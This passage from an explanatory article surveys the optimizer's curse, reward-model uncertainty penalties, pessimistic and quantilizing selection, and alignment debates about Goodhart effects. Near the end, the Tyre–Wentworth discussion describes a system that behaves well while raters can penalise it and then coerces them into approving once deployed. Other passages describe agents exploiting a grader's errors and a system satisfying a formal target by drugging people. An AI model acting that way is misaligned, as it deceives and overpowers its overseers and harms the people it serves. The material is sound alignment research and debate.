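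PACE's success may not come from the betting, because an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did about equally well in both experiments. When the real gain available was smaller, about 18 points, PACE captured 14 on average, while greedy acceptance captured all 18 but also accepted some harmful changes.

The 5% guarantee applies to each change, not to a whole run. If a loop tests 100 useless changes, PACE may accept as many as five on average. Hu and Tang add that the guarantee requires a candidate chosen in advance and fresh questions. Picking the best of four rewrites before testing it, or reusing questions across rounds, invalidates the guarantee.

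PACE is also very strict on short tests. In the earlier example, the Bayes threshold required the new version to get four more answers right than the current one, while PACE requires at least eight more. When Hu and Tang made single decisions using 16 questions, PACE raised accuracy by an average of 0.02 points, compared with 0.28 for the Bayes rule. ZayxShawn acknowledges that PACE is the wrong tool when real gains are tiny and missing one is worse than accepting a bad change.

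### Checking the gain after the search

A developer can measure the final gain correctly without altering how the loop selects changes. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and a late version on 64 questions that the loop had not used for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, compared with 1,280 for a 20-round loop with 16 test questions.

For loops with 16 questions, the measured gain was 10.8 points too high on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. Shrinking each accepted gain, using only the loop's own records, removed most of the average bias but left a typical error of 10.7 points. Testing on the 64 new questions removed the bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points, which is still nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points. Measuring gains of a few points reliably would take several hundred questions. The test on new questions also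 has to come after the developer has chosen a run, because using it to pick the best of many runs makes it another selection score.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, offer a more elaborate method called SIREN for reporting results after a search. It works as follows:

1. Fix the list of instructions that the search produced, and collect questions that the search didn't use.
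2. Split the questions into two halves. Use the scores on one half to give each instruction a weight, and measure the weighted average accuracy on the other half.
3. Repeat this for ten random splits and average the results.
4. Calculate a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the questions, taking into account that they affect both the weights and the measured accuracy.

In the experiments, an instruction's weight is proportional to e^accuracy, with accuracy between 0 and 1, so an instruction with 60% accuracy gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 50%. SIREN's estimate is therefore close to the average accuracy of the whole list, which may be well below that of the best instruction.

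On mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, the highest score after a random search was on average 3.1 points above the true value of SIREN's weighted mix. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this gap combines the optimizer's curse with a real difference between the best instruction and the mix. Sharper weights would bring the mix closer to the best instruction, but SIREN's confidence intervals rely on weights that change smoothly with the scores. Always choosing the top instruction would need extra assumptions.

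SIREN's guarantee applies only to one finished search and its fixed list, not to what another search would find. SIREN also doesn't improve the decisions made during the search.

### When one model both chooses and evaluates

Testing on held-out questions removes gains that came from chance in the original set of questions, but not gains that came from grading errors. If a judge that overrates confident prose both selects the changes and grades the held-out answers, the final gain will still include unearned points for confidence.

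Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, study this fault in management research. Analysts often train a model on past data to predict the result of each possible decision, choose the decisions with the best predictions, and then use predictions again to estimate the benefit. In a sample of 55 *Management Science* papers that reported such benefits, 53 did this. Of those, 35 used the same model for choosing and evaluating.

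In one example, Bastani and colleagues simulated assigning refugees to cities with limited places, with the aim of raising employment. No assignment policy could do better than random assignment in the simulated data, but the usual method estimated employment gains of about 60%. That is within the 22% to 75% range of published estimates for real refugee programs.

Training a second model on separate data doesn't necessarily solve this, because both models can make the same mistake. In a simple example from the paper, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose, peaks near the maximum dose, and then falls to zero. Suppose the benefit peaks at 1 when the dose is 99% of the maximum. A straight line fitted to unlimited data from randomly chosen doses has a typical error of only 0.06. But its highest prediction is 0.995, at the maximum dose, where the true benefit is zero. A line fitted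 to any other large sample would make the same prediction. More flexible models can fail this way too, since the methods that keep them from fitting noise can bias their predictions where data are sparse.

If past assignments were random with known probabilities, the analyst can use real outcomes instead of predictions. The analyst chooses a policy on one part of the data and evaluates it on the other, using only people whose actual assignment matches the policy's choice. Each of these people is weighted by the inverse of the probability of their assignment, the same weighting used to correct a judge's scores with human reviews. The estimate is unbiased, but with fifty equally likely cities only about 2% of people match, so it is very noisy.

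The simulation shows that the usual method can report a large gain when there is none, but it doesn't show that the real refugee programs had no benefit. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, Bansak and colleagues, who had developed one of the matching algorithms, produced new estimates of its gains that don't depend on a predictive model.

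## Penalising answers on which the reward model is uncertain

A fitted model is often least reliable where it has few data, and a search for the highest prediction tends to lead there. For a reward model, these are answers unlike the ones in its training comparisons. A selector rarely knows the error distribution for such answers, so it can't compute their posterior means. Pessimistic selection lowers each estimate by an amount that grows with its uncertainty:

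choose the answer with the highest value of (estimate − k × standard error)

### What caution costs

Suppose answer A has an estimated reward of 1.4 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and answer B has an estimated reward of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With k = 1, A's penalised score is 0.4 and B's is 1.0, so the selector picks B, as it would for any k above 0.25.

If 1.4 and 1.2 are the correct posterior means for A and B, they already account for the noise, and choosing B instead of A lowers the expected reward by 0.2. If the two posteriors are also normal and independent, A is the better answer with probability 58%.

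The penalty can be right if the estimates aren't posterior means. Suppose they are raw scores with those standard errors, and true rewards have a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Shrinkage turns A's 1.4 into 0.70 and B's 1.2 into 1.15, so B is the better choice. The penalty only approximates this correction. It has the same form as the linear rule for boxes with noisy labels, and no single value of k made that rule rank three boxes correctly.

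Avoiding a bad answer may also matter more than gaining a little reward. With normal posteriors, A has an 8% chance of a true reward below zero, and B has about a one-in-a-billion chance. Economists often represent this aversion with the utility −e^(−aR), under which a normally distributed reward is worth its mean minus a/2 times its variance. B is then the better choice if a is above 0.42.

Pessimism can also limit the worst-case loss. Suppose every answer's true reward lies within k standard errors of its estimate, and the penalised score is the estimate minus k standard errors. The chosen answer's true reward is then at least its penalised score, which is at least the penalised score of the truly best answer. That score is at most 2k standard errors below the best answer's true reward, so the loss is at most 2k times the best answer's standard error. Without the penalty, the possible loss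 also depends on the chosen answer's standard error, which tends to be large when the search covers many answers.

This guarantee holds only if every interval contains the true value. With 512 answers and independent normal errors, k must be about 3.9 for that to happen with 95% probability.

### Measuring unfamiliarity

A reward model normally gives a score without a standard error. *From Curiosity to Caution* replaces the standard error with a measure of how unfamiliar an answer is:

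1. Have the language model answer a set of ordinary questions.
2. Run these answers through the reward model and record its internal activations, the numbers it computes partway through.
3. Train a second, usually simpler network to predict those activations from the text.
4. When choosing among new answers, subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from each score.

The second network should predict well on answers like those it trained on and badly on others. It can be trained without human labels. The idea reverses a technique called curiosity, which gives a learning system a bonus for reaching situations it predicts badly.

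The paper supports the method with a simple mathematical model in which each answer is a list of normally distributed features, some familiar and some not. True reward depends only on the familiar features. The reward model weights these correctly, but it also gives weight to the unfamiliar ones, which adds an independent normal error to the score.

If this error has the same variance as true reward, best-of-N obtains 71% of the best available reward at every N. With 512 answers, that is 2.15 out of 3.04 standard deviations of true reward. As with other independent normal errors, best-of-N keeps improving as N grows, so the model doesn't reproduce the decline that the method is meant to prevent.

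The penalised rule subtracts the overall size of an answer's unfamiliar part. Its average shortfall from the best answer stays below a fixed limit for every N, so its share of the best available reward approaches 100% as N grows. This limit can be large, and the penalty can do harm at small N. With 16 answers, one unfamiliar feature and the smallest penalty the theorem allows, the rule averages at least 1.40, compared with 1.25 for best-of-N. With very many unfamiliar features and the same error variance, it averages only about 1.12, because the size of the unfamiliar part then varies mostly for reasons unrelated to the error and the penalty mainly adds noise.

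### Where the penalty helped

In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers per question, and a small reward model, OASST, scored them. The second network trained only on answers to grade-school problems from GSM8K. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Questions | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
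| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| Varied reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Hard) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline in accuracy. The paper reports relative improvements of 4.2% over the reward model's peak accuracy and 15.5% over its final accuracy. The 15.5% figure matches the gain from the reward model's accuracy at N = 512 to the combined rule's peak. When both use 512 answers, the combined rule is 9.6 percentage points ahead.

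On the other two sets, selecting the most familiar answer without using the reward model worked better. The combined rule's performance still declined sharply on BIG-Bench Hard. The paper attributes this to the reward model's reliance on misleading patterns when problems are much harder than those it was trained on.

The penalty worked even on its own, which suggests that familiar answers were more likely to be right in these tests. Format may be part of the reason. The instructions asked for the final number after a particular marker, and in one example the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the marker first out of 1,000. The penalty moved it to 996th. A simple format check might have achieved some of the same gain, but the experiments didn't include one. On problems where most answers share a mistake, the penalty could favour answers that make it.

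The prediction error also isn't a standard error in units of reward, and its usefulness depends on how the second network is built. More complex networks predicted the activations about twice as accurately as simpler ones, but penalising answers with them gave an accuracy of 78.4% to 80.2% at N = 512, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% with the simpler ones. The paper suggests that the complex networks also predicted the activations for unfamiliar answers too well. Predicting the outputs of a random network, as an older version of curiosity does, never raised accuracy at N = 512 above 74.9%.

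The strength of the penalty matters too. On a scale from 0 (reward model only) to 1 (penalty only), strengths of 0.6 and 0.8 gave 80.2% and 81.0% at N = 512, but 0.2 gave 72.5%. A developer therefore needs some answers of known quality to choose the strength.

### Limiting the search instead of the score

Another approach needs no uncertainty estimate for individual answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that the reward model's mean squared error, ε², is small over the language model's ordinary answers. The error can still be large on rare answers. If all the error falls on 1% of answers, the mean squared error on those answers is 100ε².

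How much this matters depends on how rare the desired answers are. Let q(y) be the probability that the language model writes answer y, and p*(y) its probability under the selection that the developer would like to achieve. The coverage coefficient is

C = average of p*(y)/q(y) over answers drawn from p*

Choosing at random among the best 1% of answers would make each of them 100 times as likely, so C would be 100. Huang and colleagues prove that, when C is at least 16, no method that relies on the scores and the language model's probabilities can guarantee a loss below √(Cε²)/4. For C = 100 and ε = 0.02, this bound is 0.05.

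Best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely, so the effect of rare errors grows with N. Suppose 1% of answers are good, with a true reward of 0.9, and the reward model scores them correctly. Another 0.04% are worthless but score 1, and the rest are worthless and score 0. The mean squared error is 0.0004, so ε is only 0.02. Best-of-N returns a good answer when the sample includes at least one good answer and no overrated one. This probability peaks at 84% near N = 325 and falls to 2% at N = 10,000.

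Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, instead aims to return each answer with probability

p(y) = q(y) × max(0, (score − c)/β)

The cutoff c makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a higher β makes the selection more cautious. The algorithm estimates c from a sample of answers. It then goes through answers one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to the factor after q(y). *Best-of-Tails* uses this cautious rule when many scores lie near the maximum.

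In the example, β = 0.005 gives a cutoff of 0.42. Good answers become 95 times as likely and overrated ones 115 times as likely, so the algorithm returns a good answer 95% of the time. Sampling more answers brings the algorithm closer to this figure, but would eventually ruin best-of-N.

With a suitable β and enough answers, the algorithm's loss is at most a constant multiple of √(Cε²), the same form as the theoretical minimum. Sampling more answers doesn't weaken this guarantee, but accuracy that starts above the guaranteed level can still fall toward it. Best-of-N with the right N can come close to the same result if the desired selection doesn't raise any answer's probability by much more than a factor of C. Otherwise, as the reward model improves, best-of-N's worst-case loss shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the algorithm's shrinks in proportion to ε.

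The best β depends on C and ε, which the developer usually doesn't know. In the example, a β of 0.05 would be far too cautious and return a good answer only 19% of the time.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics and science questions, using four reward models and up to 8,192 answers per question. When OASST scored GSM8K answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic algorithm raised it by 0.9%, which was within the margin of error. With two stronger reward models on the same questions, best-of-N did about as well as the pessimistic algorithm or slightly better. Many of the differences between the methods were not statistically significant, even though the researchers used the best β for their own. They point out that these answers are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts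 that best-of-N with a good N is nearly optimal in that case.

*From Curiosity to Caution* criticises this approach for treating all rare answers alike, including those that are rare because they are unusually good. A penalty on individual answers can avoid this problem only if it distinguishes rare answers that the reward model scores correctly from those it scores incorrectly.

### A reward model with a posterior

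Bayesian statistics offers a more principled way to estimate uncertainty. Training produces one set of weights, but other sets might fit the training comparisons almost as well. An answer's score is uncertain if those sets would give it very different scores. An ensemble provides a few such sets by training several models. A Laplace approximation estimates the spread of scores from a single trained model.

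Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, apply this to LoRA weights, a small set of weights that developers add to a large model so that they can adapt it without changing the rest:

1. Assume a normal prior over these weights and train the model as usual to find their most probable values.
2. Measure how steeply the log posterior curves downward around those values, and approximate the posterior by a normal distribution whose covariance Σ is the inverse of that curvature. Combinations of weights that the comparisons barely constrain get a large variance.
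3. For each answer, calculate g, the slopes of its score with respect to the weights. The variance of the score is then approximately gᵀΣg.

For example, suppose a reward model has one weight for clarity, with a posterior variance of 0.01, and one for tables, with a posterior variance of 1. The second variance is larger because few training answers contained tables. An answer with a clarity of 2 and no table has a score variance of 2² × 0.01 = 0.04, or a standard deviation of 0.2. Adding one table raises the standard deviation to 1.02. These are roughly the uncertainties of B and A, respectively, at the start.

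Yang and colleagues subtracted k times either the standard deviation or the variance of the reward estimate from each answer's score. They tested both penalties with a 70-million-parameter reward model trained on preferences from a 7-billion-parameter model. A third model wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Without a penalty, the larger model's score for the selected answer eventually fell as N, the number of answers considered, grew. Both penalties improved the results considerably, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better.

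They also give an example of an answer that such a penalty should catch. After long training against a small reward model, a language model answered a question about charitable companies by repeating phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The small reward model gave this answer a score of 7.1, while the larger one gave it −0.9.

Later comparisons suggest that the quality of these uncertainty estimates depends heavily on how developers build the reward model. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ensemble and Bayesian methods on accuracy and calibration. It counts a preference as confident if the uncertainty intervals of the two answers don't overlap, and ranks methods higher if they are often confident when right and rarely confident when wrong. Model size and starting weights mattered most. Most earlier work started from general-purpose language models, but the results suggest that models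 already tuned for reward modelling would have been a better starting point.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tested how well uncertainty estimates identify the answers that a reward model scores accurately. Existing methods generally beat random selection, but their results varied across three preference datasets. The paper's own method did best throughout, a result that other researchers would need to confirm.

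### Errors that the training data contain

All these methods look for answers about which the reward model has learned too little. They can't be expected to find errors that it learned from plentiful but biased data.

Suppose the people who supplied the training comparisons prefer a confident answer to an equally good plain one 88% of the time. Under the usual preference model, this gives confidence a bonus of 2 points, although its true value is zero. With 100 such comparisons, the reward model's estimate of the bonus has a standard error of about 0.31. With 10,000, the standard error falls to 0.03, but the estimate is still 2. The extra data reduces the model's uncertainty without correcting its error, so a penalty of three standard errors would remove only 0.09 of the 2 points.

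*From Curiosity to Caution* excludes this case from its mathematical model by assuming that the reward model is right about familiar features. Yang and colleagues' experiment also excludes it, because the same larger model supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so any bias in its preferences would have counted as quality. *RewardUQ* scores predictions against recorded preferences, so a reward model that reproduces the labellers' bias counts as correct.

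*RewardUQ* also describes reward models that predict a variance for each answer's reward, to represent noise in the preferences themselves. That variance could reveal questions on which people disagree, but not a bias that nearly everyone shares. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proposes a reward model that updates its posterior from a few demonstrations given at test time. Such demonstrations could correct the bonus for confidence if they come from someone who doesn't share the bias.

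A penalty for uncertainty can make a learned bias worse. Suppose a reward model scores a confident answer 2 points above an equally good plain one. The plain style is rare in the training data, so the plain answer's score has a standard error of 0.5, compared with 0.03 for the confident answer. A penalty of three standard errors lowers the plain answer's score by 1.5 points and the confident answer's by 0.09, which widens the gap to 3.4 points.

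## Whether a Bayesian selector can rely on its own error model

Penalizing uncertainty can favour the wrong answer if the uncertainty estimate misses a bias in the training data. Choosing by posterior mean carries a similar risk, because the mean is only as reliable as the prior and error distribution used to compute it.

### What correct beliefs guarantee

The 2023 *AISC team report*, by a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, examines this risk. It starts from the guarantee behind Smith and Winkler's remedy, that choosing by posterior mean leaves no expected disappointment if rewards and errors occur as often as the selector believes. The chosen action may still turn out badly, but no other choice was better given what the selector knew.

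The guarantee equates the average the selector calculates from its own prior before deciding with an average that depends on how often rewards of each size actually occur. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post, points out that people usually express ignorance by choosing a prior wider than the real distribution. They then shrink the scores too little, so they are still somewhat disappointed.

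### Errors that change the ranking

When the noise is normal and equal across options, a prior of the wrong width distorts the estimate of the winner's value but doesn't change which option wins. The AISC team's toy cases use other kinds of error, for which the option with the highest score is often the wrong choice.

In one case, true rewards are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Each action's error is normal, with a standard deviation that the selector doesn't know. These standard deviations vary across actions and average 0.3. Expected true reward falls from about 0.31 at a score of 0.5 to 0.20 at a score of 1 and 0.15 at a score of 2, because a very high score mostly indicates a noisy measurement, as in Neyman's trials of unknown quality.

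In another case, which the team calls "Goodhart's rollercoaster", errors cluster around −1, 0 and +1. Suppose the error is always exactly one of these values, and true rewards again lie between −0.5 and 0.5. A score of 0.4 then means a true reward of 0.4, a score of 0.6 means −0.4, and a score of 1.4 means 0.4 again. Expected reward rises and falls repeatedly as the score increases, so even a moderate score can be misleading.

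The team also simulated a mixture of safe actions, whose scores track true reward, and unsafe actions, whose scores carry almost no information about it. A selector that could identify the unsafe actions would ignore their scores, so the difficulty arises when it can't tell them from the safe ones.

Suppose true rewards have mean 0 and variance 1, and 1 action in 100 is unsafe. The noise variance is 0.25 for safe actions and 24 for unsafe ones. The next table compares the expected true reward at each score with the estimates of two mistaken selectors.

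| Score | Correct expectation | If the selector believes 1 in 10,000 is unsafe | If the selector believes all are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 1.69 | 3.17 | 3.20 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 3.13 | 4.00 |

With correct beliefs, the selector would prefer a score near 3.3, where expected true reward peaks at 2.33. If it believed that only 1 action in 10,000 is unsafe, it would prefer a score near 4.6, expecting a true reward of 3.45 but getting 0.62.

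### Does another layer of beliefs help?

A selector that can't compute the ideal posterior mean has to maximise an approximation to it. The approximation has its own errors, so the selector tends to choose an action that the approximation overrates. The AISC team calls this a second-level Goodhart's law.

The selector could also model its uncertainty about its own beliefs, but the team suspects that this would only move the problem up a level. They argue that the original beliefs should already include everything the selector knows, so if modeling that uncertainty improves them, the selector must have formed them badly. The team presents this as an intuition, not a proof.

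The argument is formally right, because averaging over several possible priors gives another prior. But selectors often form their beliefs badly, and adding a layer of uncertainty about the prior can then help a great deal. Suppose the selector in the example thinks the share of unsafe actions is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Before learning anything from other scores, it would put the chance that an action is unsafe at about 1 in 200. It would prefer a score near 3.5 and get 2.29, almost the maximum.

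A further layer also lets the selector learn from the scores as a group. Ten thousand scores would include about 100 from unsafe actions, many of them far too high or low to come from safe ones. The selector could use these extreme scores to correct its estimate of how common unsafe actions are. The hierarchical prior that Smith and Winkler suggest, which treats the prior's own settings as uncertain, works this way.

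But adding layers cannot help if every model the selector considers omits the real error. For example, a selector that treats fixed error as quality would remain wrong at every layer.

### Why a wide search makes mistakes worse

Yudkowsky described this problem earlier in *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in the online reference work Arbital. The term combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people try to maximise it. He argues that Smith and Winkler's remedy assumes a perfect prior and perfect variance estimates, and that a search over enough options will find any large flaw in either.

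In the example with unsafe actions, a search over 16 actions has only about a 3% chance of including an unsafe one that scores above 4, while a search over 10,000 includes about 21 of them. A mistaken belief about unsafe actions therefore rarely affects a small search but almost always affects a large one.

Yudkowsky also considers an AI system that knows it is uncertain about human values and avoids options that might be bad. He distinguishes what people value from the formal target programmers give the system. As the system learns, it becomes more certain about the formal target, but any difference between that target and human values remains.

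In his example, programmers define human values by reference to the human brain. At first, the system knows little about brains and treats human objections as evidence about its target. Later it understands the brain completely and concludes that giving people heroin best satisfies the definition. It no longer learns from their objections and has lost the uncertainty that made it cautious.

Yudkowsky worries, however, that a system uncertain enough to avoid every such mistake might never act, or that programmers would switch off its caution in cases that seemed safe.

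He acknowledges that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse. The article credits Scott Garrabrant with observing that the curse does little harm when true reward and score are jointly normal and positively correlated.

### When no hypothesis is correct

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), alignment researcher Abram Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning solves the kind of Goodhart problem that comes from random error. He argues that Bayesian guarantees often depend on realizability, the assumption that at least one of the selector's hypotheses is exactly true. An AI system is a small part of a much more complicated world, so its hypotheses are unlikely to include a complete description of it.

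A broad prior that includes the truth doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a system gives 30% probability to the correct description of what people want and 70% to a wrong one. A cautious plan is worth 0.6 under both descriptions. A second plan is worth 0 under the correct description and 1 under the wrong one. The second plan has the higher expected value, 0.7, so the system chooses it even though it is worthless to people. Demski concludes that, in the worst case, a correct hypothesis needs a probability above one half to be guaranteed any influence.

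Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticising, replied that losing something important may have a value far below zero. If the second plan were worth −5 under the correct description, its expected value would fall to −0.8 and the system would reject it. Armstrong agrees that realizability is necessary. He hopes to ensure it by defining human preferences through an explicit procedure and using a set of hypotheses large enough to contain whatever the procedure produces.

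Another commenter suggested that the system should ask people whenever its plausible hypotheses give conflicting ratings to a plan. No hypothesis has to be fully correct for this to work, as long as each plan that people would reject gets a low rating from at least one of them. Demski replied that asking questions takes resources, and that the available evidence may eventually fail to distinguish between the remaining hypotheses. The system could then still choose an unusual plan that most of them rate very highly but one rates as terrible.

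He mentions raising each value to the power of its hypothesis's probability and multiplying the results, instead of averaging the values. The second plan would then score 0 and the cautious plan 0.6. But a plan would score 0 if its value were 0 under any hypothesis, however unlikely.

Demski thinks calibration may deal with random error better than Bayesian reasoning does. A selector is calibrated if, for each reward it predicts, the average actual reward equals the prediction. Suppose options with predicted values above 0.99 are worth only 0.5 on average. A selector that learns to be calibrated would lower those predictions, so an option with a prediction of 0.989 might rank first instead. Some learning methods can achieve calibration without assuming that any of their hypotheses is true.

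Calibration requires feedback about true rewards, and Demski notes that a selector can't rely on its calibration for extreme values it has rarely encountered. Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee good choices, because a selector that predicts the average reward for every option is perfectly calibrated but has no basis for choosing among them.

### Priors with little evidence behind them

A similar dispute arose over charity evaluation. *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when people don't understand their own uncertainty. Its example is treating children for light infections with certain intestinal worms. Evaluators estimate the benefit by extrapolating from a study in an area with much heavier infections and additional kinds of worm. This requires many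 discounts and probabilities, which the analyst doubts anyone can choose reliably.

A critic replied that people can still specify a prior, and that any particular prior is as hard to attack as to defend. The correction could be too large or too small, and without probabilities it is unclear how anyone would correct for the curse at all. The critic also pointed out that the curse changes the ranking only when some projects are better understood than others.

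The analyst accepts that differences in reliability matter, but says people often don't know how reliable each estimate is. They suggest favouring projects that look good under several models. Another participant replies that this creates a similar curse, because a project can look good under many models partly by luck.

Testing several priors can at least show whether the disagreement affects the decision. In the earlier example of two candidates with unequal noise, the less noisy one was the better choice for any prior mean below 1, with the prior variance fixed at 1. People who disagree about whether the mean is 0 or 0.5 can therefore still agree on the candidate, but they need more evidence if they disagree about whether it is 0 or 2.

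### Ratings that repeat the same mistake

Human ratings are an imperfect source of such evidence because people also make systematic errors. Yudkowsky has argued that a system that learns human ratings perfectly will also learn their errors, and that fully maximising those ratings would be lethal. Eli Tyre and John Wentworth discuss this claim in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023).

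Tyre asks why a slightly wrong reward model should be catastrophic. He suggests that even if people can't define happiness exactly, a trillion examples of happy and unhappy situations might define it well enough that the details left open don't matter.

Wentworth agrees that a small error would be acceptable if it were small everywhere. He worries that ratings are far from what people want in some situations, and that a powerful system would seek out those situations. He points to research in which people's reports of happiness during an activity don't match their later memories or their earlier predictions. He says that waiting in line takes up 95% of his time at a theme park but only about 30% of his memory of it.

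With these proportions, suppose each moment of waiting is worth 2 out of 10 and each moment on a ride is worth 9. The visit's average value is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 9 = 2.35, but its remembered value is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.9. A walk worth 5 throughout would have a higher average value than the visit but a lower remembered value. A reward model trained on remembered happiness would score the theme park higher, and more ratings of the same kind would only increase its confidence.

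Asking people how they feel during the visit would reveal the discrepancy but, as with two judges that disagree, it wouldn't show which measure is right. Someone must still decide how much a pleasant memory matters compared with the experience itself.

Wentworth also thinks that training on ratings would lead a system to pursue high ratings instead of happiness, because high ratings earn more reward wherever the two differ. Once deployed, it might force raters to press the approval button. Tyre objects that training would penalise such behaviour. Wentworth replies that a system that understands its training could behave well in simulations, where the real raters would mark it down for misbehaving, and then act differently once it could control those raters.

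Tyre finds the argument plausible but isn't fully convinced. He thinks a system might learn simpler values, such as not harming people, before it understands how the ratings work. He also doubts that abstract arguments can predict how advanced AI systems will develop.

Tyre and Wentworth both consider whether examining a model's internal workings could provide independent evidence. Tyre suggests that if raters had all the information the model had, it could no longer exploit gaps in their knowledge. Wentworth says this might be enough to prevent the failures they discuss, but he thinks that with such good access to the model's workings, it would make more sense to set its goals directly than to train it on ratings. He adds that even perfect ratings wouldn't determine whether a model learned to value happiness or ratings that indicate happiness.

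### Sampling from the top instead of maximising

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer avoids relying on the very highest reward estimates. It starts with a base distribution of actions that the designer trusts, such as those people might ordinarily take, ranks the actions by estimated reward, and chooses at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in that distribution. If 1 in 100,000 actions drawn from the base distribution is disastrous, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% will choose a disastrous action at most 1 time in 1,000. A selector that searches for the maximum could choose a disastrous action every time if its estimate of that action's reward were too high.

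The same reasoning also gives a bound on the effect of estimation errors, whatever their distribution. If the average size of the error is ε over the base distribution, it is at most ε/q over the quantilizer's choices. Suppose the estimates follow a standard normal distribution and ε is 0.05. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's choices have an average estimate of about 1.75, so their average true reward is at least 1.75 − 0.5 = 1.25. With q = 0.01, the average estimate rises to 2.67, but the errors could average 5, so the bound falls to −2.33, which is too low to be useful.

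With more accurate estimates, the quantilizer can safely be more selective. If ε were 0.005, sampling from the top 1% would guarantee an average true reward of at least 2.17. Demski finds this link between accuracy and safe optimisation appealing. However, the quantilizer gives up reward when the estimates are good. If the estimates were exact, the top 10% would average only 1.75, while the best of 1,000 actions would average 3.24.

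A commenter under Demski's essay objected that most of the top-ranked actions could still be strange and dangerous, since there are far more unfamiliar actions than familiar ones. Demski replied that a suitable base distribution makes unfamiliar actions unlikely from the start. The guarantee therefore depends on that distribution and on measuring ε against true reward, since biased human ratings could make the estimates look more accurate than they are. The AISC team saw quantilizers and similar methods as possible alternatives to maximising under imperfect beliefs, but had not finished testing them when it published its report.

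### Agents that do not aim for a high grade

Alignment researcher Alex Turner recommends against building agents whose main goal is to find plans that a grader will rate highly, because such an agent has a reason to look for the grader's mistakes. He doesn't object to using grades in training, or to an agent that compares a few plans and picks the one that seems best. On this view, a best-of-16 system needn't be a problem if the model that writes the answers isn't trying to get a high score.

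Turner illustrates the difference with two imaginary children. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. As he becomes more intelligent, he discovers ways to get high ratings without doing either. The other child wants to work hard and behave well, so he has no reason to deceive his mother. Turner proposes giving AI systems goals of the second kind.

A critic replied that directly held goals can be wrong too. A child who learned to value challenging work instead of a good education might take ever harder courses and get worse grades. Likewise, people who wanted an AI system to make diamonds might accidentally reward it for making pictures of diamonds, and it might then pursue pictures. The critic also questioned whether comparing only two or three plans adds any safety, because the process that generated them could already favour bad ones.

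Turner answered that slightly imperfect values can still lead to good results, whereas an agent that cares only about grades has a reason to exploit any weakness in the grader. The critic agreed that the designs differ but thought it unclear which would work better in practice. The critic also argued that a grader only needs to be robust enough that the agent can't exploit its remaining errors. Both sides relied on thought experiments, which can't show how difficult it would be to build such a grader or to give a system the right goals directly.
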